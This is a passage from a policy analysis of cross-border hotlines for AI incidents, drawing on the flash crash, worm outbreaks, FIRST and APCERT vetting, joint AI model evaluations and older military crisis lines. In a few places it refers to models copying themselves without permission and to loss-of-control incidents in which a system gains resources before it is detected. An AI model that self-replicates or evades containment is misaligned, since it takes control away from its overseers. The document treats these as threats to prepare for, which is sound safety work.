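A government can acknowledge the message, search its own networks and report back without outside help, but companies do most of the containment. A telecoms operator can block the listed addresses, though this works for only a few hours, until the agent moves to others. A cloud provider can suspend the machines running the agent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same remedy for a model that is copying itself without permission, since the model needs hardware to spread. If the incident were a fraud, the urgent call would be to a bank, which may be able to freeze a payment before the thieves move it on.

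The developer can often do the most, because it can see the account's other activity and cut the account off everywhere at once. But B may not know whom to phone. In the United States, according to Elmgren and Koh, the government's main point of contact with leading developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates their models. If A is the United States, B's quickest route to the developer may be through A's contact point, which can ask CAISI. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to expand their emergency channels with national governments, but a channel to the developer's home government does little for B unless that government passes on B's requests. B could also collect emergency numbers from the developers whose models its companies use, and agree with them beforehand how they will verify its requests. B should first ask the developer to preserve the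 logs, which the developer can do at once while its lawyers decide whether B may see them.

If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, this route may not be available because the developer has no account to block. B then has to rely on its own defences and whatever cloud providers can find.

B's reply at 05:00 should contain only what its engineers have seen, and the cause can wait for the later review. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline that assumes a finished analysis of the cause will produce unreliable reports. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue between Washington and Beijing with four functions, including consultation and review after incidents. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies hold "blameless" reviews, which look for what failed without punishing anyone.

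### The objection from speed

These steps take B more than two hours even without the review. A crisis that unfolds in milliseconds, as Tang described it, would be over long before B finished.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Tang cited, is a good test of this because investigators reconstructed it to the second. That afternoon an automated program was selling E-Minis for a fund manager. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow an index of large American companies. The times for that day come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The dates of the official reports come from *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list kept by the American futures regulator, the CFTC.

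| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 to 2.45 pm | The program sold about 35,000 contracts while buyers withdrew |
| 2.45:28 pm | The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| Just after the pause | Selling eased, and prices steadied and began to recover |
| 2.51 pm | The program stopped selling, by then into a rising market |
| 18 May 2010 | Regulators published preliminary findings |
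| 30 September 2010 | They published their main report |
| April 2015 | British police arrested a London trader whom US prosecutors accused of contributing to the crash with fake orders |

No official could have phoned the exchange in time to request the pause that began at 2.45:28. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the five-second pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and this led to the recovery. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also shows the recovery starting right after the pause.

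The software could act alone because the exchange owned the system, had written the rule in advance and could measure the trouble as a price. But the program went on selling for more than five minutes, and a pause in futures trading could not protect individual shares, which were hit by a second shortage of buyers. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains that the rules for halting the whole stock market, in place since 1988, did not stop trading because prices never fell far enough.

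Regulators and exchanges closed these gaps by talking after the crash. Staff of the SEC, the American stock market regulator, worked with the exchanges on automatic pauses for single shares, and in April 2011 the exchanges proposed price bands to replace them. For market-wide halts, regulators lowered the triggers from falls of 10, 20 and 30% to falls of 7, 13 and 20%, and shortened most halts to 15 minutes. They made those rules permanent only in 2022, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). The cross-border step, a request from American prosecutors to the British authorities, came almost five years after the crash.

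AI developers could build similar stops. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when its output meets a set condition, from "kill switches", which shut the system down or pause it. The Future Society also recommends automatic halts. But AI developers have no single number, like a share price, that they can monitor to detect when something is wrong, and they can't pause copies of a model that run on someone else's machines. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

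### How fast is too fast for a call?

An incident that starts in milliseconds may still take hours to spread. If the number of affected systems doubles every T hours and B needs D hours to protect its own, the number grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(D/T).

If D is two hours and the number doubles once a day, it grows by only 6% while B gets ready. If it doubles every hour, it grows fourfold, but a warning still protects most of the systems the incident has not reached. If it doubles every ten minutes, it grows 4,096-fold, and the call is probably too late. A line that needs 48 hours' notice, like the defence line between Washington and Beijing, would be too slow even for the incident that doubles every hour.

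Ordinary malicious software has spread at very different speeds. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. WannaCry, in 2017, spread for hours before a British researcher registered a web address that the software checked before it ran, which halted most of the spread that same day. There are too few cases to know whether an AI agent would be faster than either, because it can look for new weaknesses as it goes, or slower, because it has to work out each intrusion separately.

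Microsoft released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited about six months before that attack, and a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited about two months before that one. Warnings about known weaknesses can therefore help against attacks that are far too fast to discuss once they begin. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the weakness for at least 29 days before it told Australia.

Finding the culprit takes even longer. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. Suppose B's substations fail and its ministers suspect A. They will probably take hours or days to decide on a response, and in that time A's engineers can show that the same agent attacked A's own substations first. That would give B's ministers a reason to wait, though it would not prove A's innocence, since a weapon can escape from its owner. The call can help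 only while people are deciding whether to retaliate. If B had let software strike back automatically, A would have only seconds to call.

So Tang's point about milliseconds is a reason to build automatic stops into each system and to agree on the rules early. It is an argument against a hotline only if an incident spreads and provokes a response faster than people can talk.

### Actions agreed in advance

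Governments could save time by deciding in advance what a notification should trigger. The emergency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions are met. The experts The Future Society convened in London left open whether disclosing an incident should have automatic regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence.

Stock markets have already tried automatic responses and had false alarms. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* notes that mistaken trades could trigger the original pauses for single shares. In June 2010, mistaken trades in the shares of the Washington Post's owner set off the first such pause. The replacement blocks trades outside a price band, so a single mistaken trade no longer causes a pause. It pauses the share for five minutes only if trading can't resume within the band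 for more than 15 seconds.

A halt can also make a panic worse. Critics quoted in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* feared that investors would be even keener to sell once trading resumed. In China in January 2016, many stock traders seem to have rushed to sell before a new market-wide halt could trap them. The halt closed the market early on two days in its first week, and regulators then suspended the halt rule.

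The danger with a hotline is that B responds to a false alarm with a step that does real damage. In the earlier example, a network has 59 alarms a year, of which nine are real. Suppose that disconnecting the threatened equipment prevents 100 units of loss when the alarm is real, but causes 40 units every time. If B disconnects automatically at each alarm, it prevents 9 × 100 units and causes 59 × 40, a net loss of 1,460. Suppose instead that B first spends an hour on a check, which causes 1 unit of loss and rules out 45 of the 50 false alarms, and that the delay reduces the benefit of disconnecting by a tenth. B then prevents 9 × 90 units and causes 14 × 40 through disconnections and 59 through checks, a net gain of 191. If the delay reduced the benefit by more than about 31%, disconnecting would do more harm than good with or without the check, and B would need less harmful precautions.

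One false alarm can also trigger another. If B disconnects its substations, country C may see the power flows change and send its own alarm, which A could then mistake for independent confirmation. Every later message should therefore carry the number of the original one, so that the duty officers don't count reactions to the first alarm as new evidence.

Automatic penalties, such as blocking the services of A's largest AI developer, would also discourage A from sending warnings. A message should automatically trigger only actions that are easy to carry out and reverse: preserving logs, searching for the listed addresses, warning operators and putting an engineer on the phone. A person should decide whether to cut off a substation or a foreign company, and no notification should automatically put armed forces on alert.

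### Notice without a promise of help

A small country may receive a perfect warning and have nobody who can act on it. Governments faced this problem after Chernobyl and wrote two treaties, which they adopted on the same day in September 1986. The first is the notification convention. The second, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, covers help, and works in a different order:

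- A state that needs help asks another state or the International Atomic Energy Agency, and says what kind it needs. The accident need not have started on its territory.
- The state that receives the request must promptly say whether it can help, and on what terms. It may refuse.
- Unless the two agree otherwise, the state that asked directs the work on its own territory.

This separation of notices from hands-on help would suit an AI hotline. The sender of a notice gives up little beyond the information in it, but a foreign engineer who helps clean up a power company's network will learn where it is weak. Rivals might accept notices but never that kind of help. Wilkinson and colleagues accordingly expect rapid-response teams to start among allies, probably based in AI safety institutes.

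The European Union already has a similar arrangement for cyber incidents, with a reserve of specialists who can support members on request. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that this year's exercise was the first in the series to test the reserve, and participants had to follow set procedures to call on it. The scenario included ransomware attacks on transport authorities but was not specifically about AI.

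### National plans and exercises

A notification also has to fit into the receiving country's own emergency system. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, reprinted in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), includes AI security in a long list of things that officials should monitor, along with the weather, infectious diseases and unusual movements in finance, but not among the types of emergency it defines. The plan is often cited as a sign that Beijing takes AI emergencies seriously, but it gives AI a little less prominence than Elmgren and Koh suggest when they say it placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. An AI incident would probably be handled as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan does define and for which the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response.

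Some of the plan's rules would help a hotline. Officials must immediately report an event that could become a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the formal grade. Their reports must give the time, the place, the source of the information, the likely course of events and the measures taken, which is much of what A put in its message. But the reports go to higher levels of the party and government, and the plan has no procedure for warning another country about an AI incident. Its inquiries into the gravest emergencies are also a basis for holding people responsible, which would make it difficult to hold a blameless review with foreign engineers. Australia has a similar problem, since its Medicare inquiry was to consider criminal charges. More specific Chinese guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, set four levels of severity and describe what companies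 should do before, during and after an incident, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Such plans need practice, and several exercises have tested parts of the response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first round, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

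The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also disagreed over whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, even with possible adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. These problems support agreeing on a channel early, but they are weak evidence of how well one would work, because the players acted as national cabinets and apparently had no foreign duty officer to call.

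RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" exercises that also simulate a national meeting, that of the US president's senior security advisers. An earlier exercise by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, did aim to assess how government and industry share information with international participants, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*.

A NATO exercise came closer to the conditions of a real call, with teams taking part from Poland and from their home countries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones and that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". FDD draws lessons from the exercise for attacks that use AI. The teams came from allies that already train together, yet they still fell short of the coordination a real crisis would require.

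As of early December 2026, no published exercise seems to have required one government's contact point to warn another's about an AI incident and follow the response to its end. Running one would not be expensive. Two duty rooms could work through the substation case at night, with real staff from a developer and a power company on the phone. Observers could time each step and include a false alarm without telling either side, to see whether anyone disconnects a substation too soon.

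## How technical teams come to trust each other

Technical trust is the belief that a counterpart is competent, honest and discreet. A team can have any of these qualities without the others. A very capable team may hide its own failure, and an honest one may misread its logs or forward a confidential message to someone who leaks it to a journalist.

| Belief about the counterpart | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
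|---|---|---|
| It is competent | Other teams can reproduce its results; it gives useful answers in unannounced tests | Staff qualifications, a tidy organisation chart |
| It reports facts truthfully | It has admitted failures that it could have kept quiet | Accurate reports on matters where it had nothing to hide |
| It keeps to the handling rules | It has held sensitive information for years and none has leaked | A written policy |

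Competence is the easiest to check, because teams can set each other a problem and compare answers. Truthfulness is the hardest, because the test that matters is whether a team tells the truth when doing so is against its interests, and such occasions are rare. How a team handles messages is somewhere in between. A leak may become public, but the sender often can't tell which recipient was responsible, and if a recipient quietly passes a message to its own intelligence service, the sender may never find out.

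### How FIRST and APCERT vet their members

Teams in a large network can't all investigate one another. APCERT had 30 teams in 21 countries in 2020, according to The Daily Swig's *This is just a drill* (2020), so checking every pair would have meant 435 checks. The networks avoid most of this work by having existing members vouch for new ones.

The admission process that FIRST (2023) set out has 15 steps and takes about seven months. The main ones are:

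1. The candidate finds two full members to sponsor it, preferably teams it has already worked with. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation.
2. The candidate rates itself on a standard scale of maturity and must reach a set level on 11 items. These include a mandate from its management, a defined group of clients, the authority to help them and a code of conduct.
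3. The main sponsor visits for about a day, in person or by video, and writes a report.
4. FIRST sends the application to all member teams, which can object.
5. FIRST's board votes.

The visit mostly concerns how the candidate team handles information. In a guide for sponsors, FIRST (2020) gives the protection of confidential information as the primary reason for the visit. The sponsor checks how the candidate classifies, stores and destroys information, and who can open its incident records, because a general helpdesk sometimes has access to them. The sponsor may also interview staff to see whether they know the policies. These checks show that a team is able to keep information confidential, but a record of having done so would be stronger evidence.

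FIRST's guide says that the visit will not make other members trust the candidate, and that "Trust may develop with time and through interaction with other teams." The sponsor's job is to establish facts, not to investigate or judge. The candidate chooses its own sponsors, who will usually be teams that already like it, so every other member's chance to object is an important safeguard.

For a hotline, the biggest gap in FIRST's membership requirements is response time. Candidates must give FIRST an emergency telephone number, but they need not state a maximum response time. The maturity scale sets a minimum standard of a human reply to peer teams within two working days, and FIRST does not require candidates to meet even that. Membership is therefore decent evidence that a team exists, has a mandate and has thought about confidentiality, but no evidence that it will answer an emergency call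 at night or on a weekend.

APCERT vets candidates in a similar way. When Tonga's CERT applied, the Australian Cyber Security Centre sponsored it, and the process included an on-site visit to assess its mandate, operations and processes, the Tongan team's director told Loop Tonga. APCERT's steering committee then decides whether to admit the team. It admitted Pakistan's national team in February 2026 (ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026)).

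### What the drills test

APCERT also runs a drill every year. On 26 August 2026, 23 teams from 18 Asia-Pacific economies took part, together with two teams from partner networks of Islamic and African countries. Teams from both China and Taiwan participated. In the scenario, attackers had taken over remote management software, which IT departments use to control many computers from a distance. Taiwan's coordination centre, TWCERT/CC (2026), reports that it examined the compromised systems, traced the attackers' path and simulated helping the affected organisations.

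The 2025 drill dealt more directly with AI. Its theme was ransomware and generative AI, and according to TWCERT/CC (2025), part of the scenario involved malicious code that an AI system had unintentionally produced. But the teams were still practising on a computer intrusion, which they already know how to handle, rather than on a model behaving unexpectedly.

TWCERT/CC gives no scores or times for either drill, and APCERT doesn't seem to have published any. In an earlier drill, in March 2020, 32 teams had to help a fictional company through a malware infection and a data breach in eight stages, and only nine finished on time. Outsiders can't tell whether the task was very hard or many of the teams were slow. APCERT's steering committee told The Daily Swig that the drill was a rehearsal and not a competition. That approach makes sense if the aim is to get weak teams to take part, but a government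 deciding whom to call first would want to know which teams finished on time.

Drills like these are good evidence that the teams are competent and can find each other's contact details. They are little evidence of honesty, because the company in the scenario is invented and no team loses anything by reporting exactly what it finds.

### When the people leave

Responders often say that they trust people, not institutions, and parts of the system do depend on personal contact. An archived version of FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process* recommends the annual conference as a good place to find sponsors. Singapore hosted the yearly incident drill of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) 19 times before first bringing the participants together in one place in October 2025, when it expected 36 responders (CSA's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore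 for the First Time* (2025)).

No published study seems to measure how much of the trust between response teams rests on personal acquaintance, or what happens to that trust when people change jobs. This is a serious gap because Tang's proposal depends on the answer.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the problem could be large. Suppose one person at A's contact point knows one person at B's, and each has a one-in-three chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still there after two years is

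(2/3)² × (2/3)² ≈ 20%.

If three people on each side all know one another and leave independently, the chance that each side still has at least one of them after two years is about 69%. The figures are invented, and 69% would be too optimistic if a reorganisation moved a whole team at once. Still, a network should probably introduce whole teams to each other rather than only their heads.

FIRST partly guards against the effects of staff turnover by admitting teams instead of individuals. Each team names a primary and a secondary representative and agrees to review its details every year. A new representative inherits the membership but not the predecessor's friendships. A departing officer can help by bringing the successor into a few calls and handing over a record of past exchanges, which the successor can use from the first day. The record would show what the other team reported, whether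 it turned out to be right, and whether anything sent to that team ever leaked.

### Testing AI models together

AI evaluators have had much less time to get to know each other. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates the network (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). China, India and Taiwan are not members.

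The network has published three joint tests:

| Published | What the members tested | Who led | A lesson about method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Small differences in set-up changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Whether models' safeguards hold in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia and Japan repeated tests to see whether different computing set-ups mattered |
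| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and hacking tasks | Singapore for fraud and leaks, United Kingdom for hacking | AI systems are unreliable judges of what agents do |

The November 2024 pilot is the most instructive for a hotline. Three institutes gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same mathematics test, preceded by eight worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model was allowed to reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

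Singapore's first result implied that the model made mistakes almost three times as often (10.1% against 3.8%). If two governments found the same discrepancy during a crisis while measuring how often a model helps with an attack, each might suspect the other of hiding something when the real cause was a length limit in one team's script.

Some of the differences came from the teams' choices rather than from mistakes. Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, largely because the American team had worked harder on its instructions to the model. Both scores are valid, since one measures the model in casual use and the other measures it with carefully written instructions. An officer who passes on a score should therefore say how the evaluators got it, and a colleague who has taken part in such a comparison will know to ask.

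In the third exercise, the institutes used two AI models to judge whether an agent had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and for most languages the judges were too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A notification based on such verdicts should state whether a person has read the transcripts, especially if the agent was not working in English.

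The exercises give members uneven evidence about each other. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each institute did in each test. They found that the institutes leading the tests also ran the models, but found no record of Kenya or Canada running them in any test. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Singapore ran them. Other members can therefore judge how well Kenya designs a test and analyses the results, but they have not seen whether it could run one alone at night. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. They propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part, which would also suit a hotline.

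### Would they share bad news?

Joint tests make a hotline call easier, as AI Safety Asia hopes, because the evaluators know whom to contact and what a test score means. It is much less clear that the tests make a government willing to report something damaging about itself.

The subject matter was not very sensitive. The pilot used public benchmarks that the members already thought too easy for current models. In the third exercise, neither agent behaved safely in more than about 57% of tasks in any language. But the institutes labelled the models only with letters, so no developer was embarrassed and no government had to defend one. Anonymity probably helped the members to be frank, but a crisis notification has to name the system.

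One small fact does count in the network's favour. The members published Singapore's first score next to the corrected one, although they could have printed only the second. How much another government should conclude from this can be worked out roughly. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A is frank about its own failures or evasive. Let f be the chance that a frank government would do what B has just seen, and e the chance that an evasive one would. The probability that A is frank is now

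f / (f + e).

Almost anyone might admit to a bug in a mathematics test, so suppose f is 0.95 and e is 0.80. B's estimate then rises from 50% to only 54%. If A instead volunteers to B that a model from A's leading developer has broken into a foreign hospital, f might be 0.80 and e 0.20, and the estimate rises from 50% to 80%. The numbers are guesses, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact values, because an admission is stronger evidence of honesty when an evasive government would have avoided making it.

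Governments could produce some of that evidence without waiting for a disaster. Each institute could regularly report minor failures of its own country's models to the others, naming the models. Organisers could also run a drill in which one team discovers that its own fictional government caused the incident, and an actor playing the minister asks the team to keep quiet until Monday. The drill would be weaker evidence than the reports, because people behave better in a game than when their careers are at risk, but it would at least show which teams have never thought about what they would do in that situation.

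Even then, evaluators could vouch only for each other's honesty, not for what their governments will let them send.

### Why a line needs routine traffic

A line used only for emergencies will be silent for months, and its users will learn nothing about each other in that time. The silence also makes every call alarming. When A's officers finally call, B's officers will assume the worst before they have read the message. If A's officers send something minor every week, they can also ask a tentative question without alarming a minister.

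Incident response teams already exchange some messages of this kind. Japan's communications ministry lists a voluntary programme of mutual notification among its cybersecurity activities with ASEAN (MIC, 2025). AI evaluators have less contact of this kind. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test after the one in July 2025. Their network has kept meeting, and in 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide is useful, but writing it doesn't give night staff practice in answering each other.

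Teams could share material such as corrected test results, newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards, and false alarms with their causes explained. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding details that could help an attacker, and the same rule would work here. The items should be few and short so that small states can keep up with them.

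Routine messages can also test whether members keep information confidential. One member could send each of the others a slightly different wording of a harmless note. If a version became public, its wording would show whose copy had leaked. The members should agree to this beforehand, because a team that discovers a secret test will reasonably conclude that the others don't trust it.

### Measuring readiness

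Governments can measure some of this instead of relying on impressions. These five measures would cover most of it:

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement time | Time until a person replies, at random hours; report the median and the slowest tenth | Automatic replies; tests held only in office hours |
| Share of test calls answered | Unannounced calls throughout the year | Too few calls |
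| Accuracy of relayed facts | Send ten facts and ask the last person in the chain to write down what arrived | Treating a typing error and a wrong system name as equal |
| Share of incidents heard from the counterpart first | Compare notifications with incidents that later became public | Very few cases; incidents that never became public |
| Known breaches of handling labels | Count them, with the circumstances | Leaks that nobody noticed |

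The first three measure competence, the fourth truthfulness and the fifth handling.

The number of tests strongly affects how well they measure the share of calls answered. A line that fails one call in five has a 7% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), so a perfect year doesn't rule out a line that unreliable. Weekly tests would almost certainly expose it within a year, but a line that fails one call in 20 would still have a 7% chance of passing all 52.

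Messages lose more accuracy than people expect as they are passed along. Suppose a warning containing ten facts goes through three handovers, from A's engineers to A's contact point, then to B's contact point and finally to a power company. If each fact has a 95% chance of being passed on correctly at each handover, about 8.6 of the ten will arrive intact on average, but the chance that all ten do is only 21%. At 99% per handover, the chance that all ten do rises to 74%.

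The joint tests provide a real example of specialists mixing up two systems. In the hacking part of the third exercise, the institutes varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that higher temperatures made Model E perform worse and left Model F largely unaffected. The summary on the British institute's website reverses the two models. Specialists wrote both texts about their own work, in the same language and with no emergency under way. The mistake was harmless here, but in a warning about which of two controllers to disconnect, it would send engineers to the wrong one unless the sender caught it in the receiver's acknowledgement.

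## What political conflict does to crisis lines

A line can pass every test in peacetime and still go dead in a quarrel. Tang's claim that a regional network needs technical trust but not political alignment can mean three things:

- Governments can run a hotline without agreeing on AI policy.
- They can run it while they are on bad terms.
- Their specialists can keep it going without political permission.

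The history of older crisis lines supports the first reading and mostly contradicts the third. The second holds for some lines but not others, sometimes even when both lines connect the same two governments in the same year.

### Without agreement on policy

The United States and Russia disagree on what to call the subject. American officials speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks and data. Russian officials prefer "international information security", which also covers what people publish online. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin nevertheless issued a joint statement on threats "to or in the use of" information technology. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a chapter from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, the Americans contributed the first half of that phrase and the Russians the second. The statement provided for a link between the two national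 computer emergency response teams (CERTs), a cyber link between the nuclear risk reduction centres, a line between the Kremlin and the White House, and a working group meeting twice a year.

Neither side had to change its policy. Similarly, two governments could disagree about whether to license AI models and still agree to report an agent that attacks power stations. But they do have to agree on which incidents the line covers. If only one of them counts a chatbot's political answers as an AI incident, it will feel ignored when it reports them, and the other will feel pestered.

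### While relations are bad

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, drones and artillery. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations phoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm Indian time. American officials had been pressing both sides to stop, so the line may have been a way to communicate the agreement more than a cause of it. But it was already in place, and the two offices were used to it because they normally speak every week. The two countries also exchange lists of their nuclear sites every 1 January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. They did so in 2026 for the 35th year in a row, less than eight months after the fighting.

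Advance notice of missile launches is one kind of message that Russia and the United States have kept exchanging during the war in Ukraine. Under another agreement of 1988, each tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given brief notice through the nuclear risk reduction channel, and the Kremlin said the notice came half an hour before the launch. The Oreshnik has a shorter range than the missiles the agreement covers, so Russia probably was not required to give notice. It presumably did so because American satellites would see the launch and might mistake it for a nuclear attack.

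The same two centres had already stopped exchanging most of their other messages. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to report changes in its forces. The two countries exchanged over 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, according to the San Antonio Observer. That works out to nearly six a day. The United States responded that June by stopping its own treaty notifications, but both countries said they would go on announcing missile launches. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

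Even the launch notices may be hard to extend. In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry said it did not consider the appeal addressed to it (Vedomosti, *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). That response makes a wider agreement less likely, though it does not mean that Russia has stopped sending the older notices.

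Crisis lines with China have a worse record. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, killing three people, and Washington said it had used an outdated map. President Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call until 14 May. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered during both crises.

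In the two later cases, Beijing gave reasons. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, citing the visit. One was a yearly meeting, dating from 1998, for the two navies to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. China did not formally suspend the defence telephone line, but Karson and Koh think the cancellations made it unusable in practice. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The American defence secretary asked for a call the same day, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for one.

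The maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024 after a 20-month suspension. Presidents Biden and Xi had met and agreed to restore military contacts. American and Chinese ships and aircraft had kept meeting in the same waters during the suspension, so the talks were still needed.

Japan has had similar trouble with China. The two defence ministries opened a hotline in March 2023. Japanese officials said it had been used once, for a courtesy call of about 20 minutes, according to Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*. On 6 December 2025 a fighter from a Chinese aircraft carrier pointed its radar at Japanese jets, which can be a step towards firing. The hotline again seemed not to be working, according to Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025). Yet the two navies had been in contact at ship level. A Chinese outlet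 released a recording in which the Chinese navy apparently told a Japanese ship that flight training was about to begin. The ministries then argued in public about what the message had contained. Japan's defence minister accepted that China had given notice but said the notice lacked "sufficient information" to avoid danger (Jiji Press' *Koizumi Raps China's Info Prior to Radar Incident as Insufficient* (2025)).

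North Korea has stopped answering South Korea's calls several times. In June 2020 it cut the lines over leaflets that defectors had sent across the border. It restored them in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over a military exercise, resumed in October and stopped again on 7 April 2023. But North Korea has kept using a separate phone at the border village of Panmunjom, which connects its army to the United Nations Command, led by an American general. In October 2024 it phoned American forces to say that its troops were about to build fortifications along the border, so that nobody would misjudge the work.

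In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the incident the line was meant to handle also caused the dispute. An AI incident could easily do the same. If an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese port, Beijing will be furious just when its engineers most need to hear from the agent's developer. A line that works only while the governments are on speaking terms would still help with stolen models or criminal attacks on both countries, but not with the kind of accident most likely to start a conflict.

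A hotline can also go unused when governments are on speaking terms. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. India didn't acknowledge the accident until two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline between the military directors to report it immediately. The same hotline worked in 2025. Officers may find it easier to propose a ceasefire than to admit that their own side has launched a missile by mistake.

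### Without political permission

Tang's claim is most attractive in its strongest form, that engineers keep in touch whatever their ministers are doing. The link between the American and Russian CERTs is a direct test of this, because both teams were technical and worked on the same subject.

The political leaders switched that cooperation on and off three times. The 2013 working group met once before the Obama administration froze it and other joint bodies because of the conflict over Ukraine. In July 2017 Putin and Donald Trump agreed to revive it, but Trump dropped the idea within days after members of Congress objected. In June 2021 Putin and Joe Biden agreed to try again, and according to PIR Center the two countries revived the line between the CERTs. They exchanged information about attacks on one country that seemed to come from the other. In January 2022 Russia arrested several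 members of REvil, a ransomware gang, after a request from the United States.

By Russian accounts, the White House ended this cooperation in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022* quotes Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian side, as saying that the Americans had left the working group and would no longer discuss critical infrastructure. TASS is a state agency and Khramov was an interested party, but the American government did say that business could not go on as usual. The two countries cooperated on cyber incidents for about 18 of the 105 months from June 2013 to March 2022. In December 2025 Khramov told the newspaper Kommersant that cooperation could start again if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*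 (2025), but nobody seems to have suggested leaving that decision to the engineers.

In September 2020, Putin asked for a dialogue between experts "without making it a hostage to our political disagreements". Tang wanted almost the same thing. It is hard for a government to insist on that separation while it invades a neighbour, and the other government may reasonably think technical contact would reward the invasion or help the invader's hackers.

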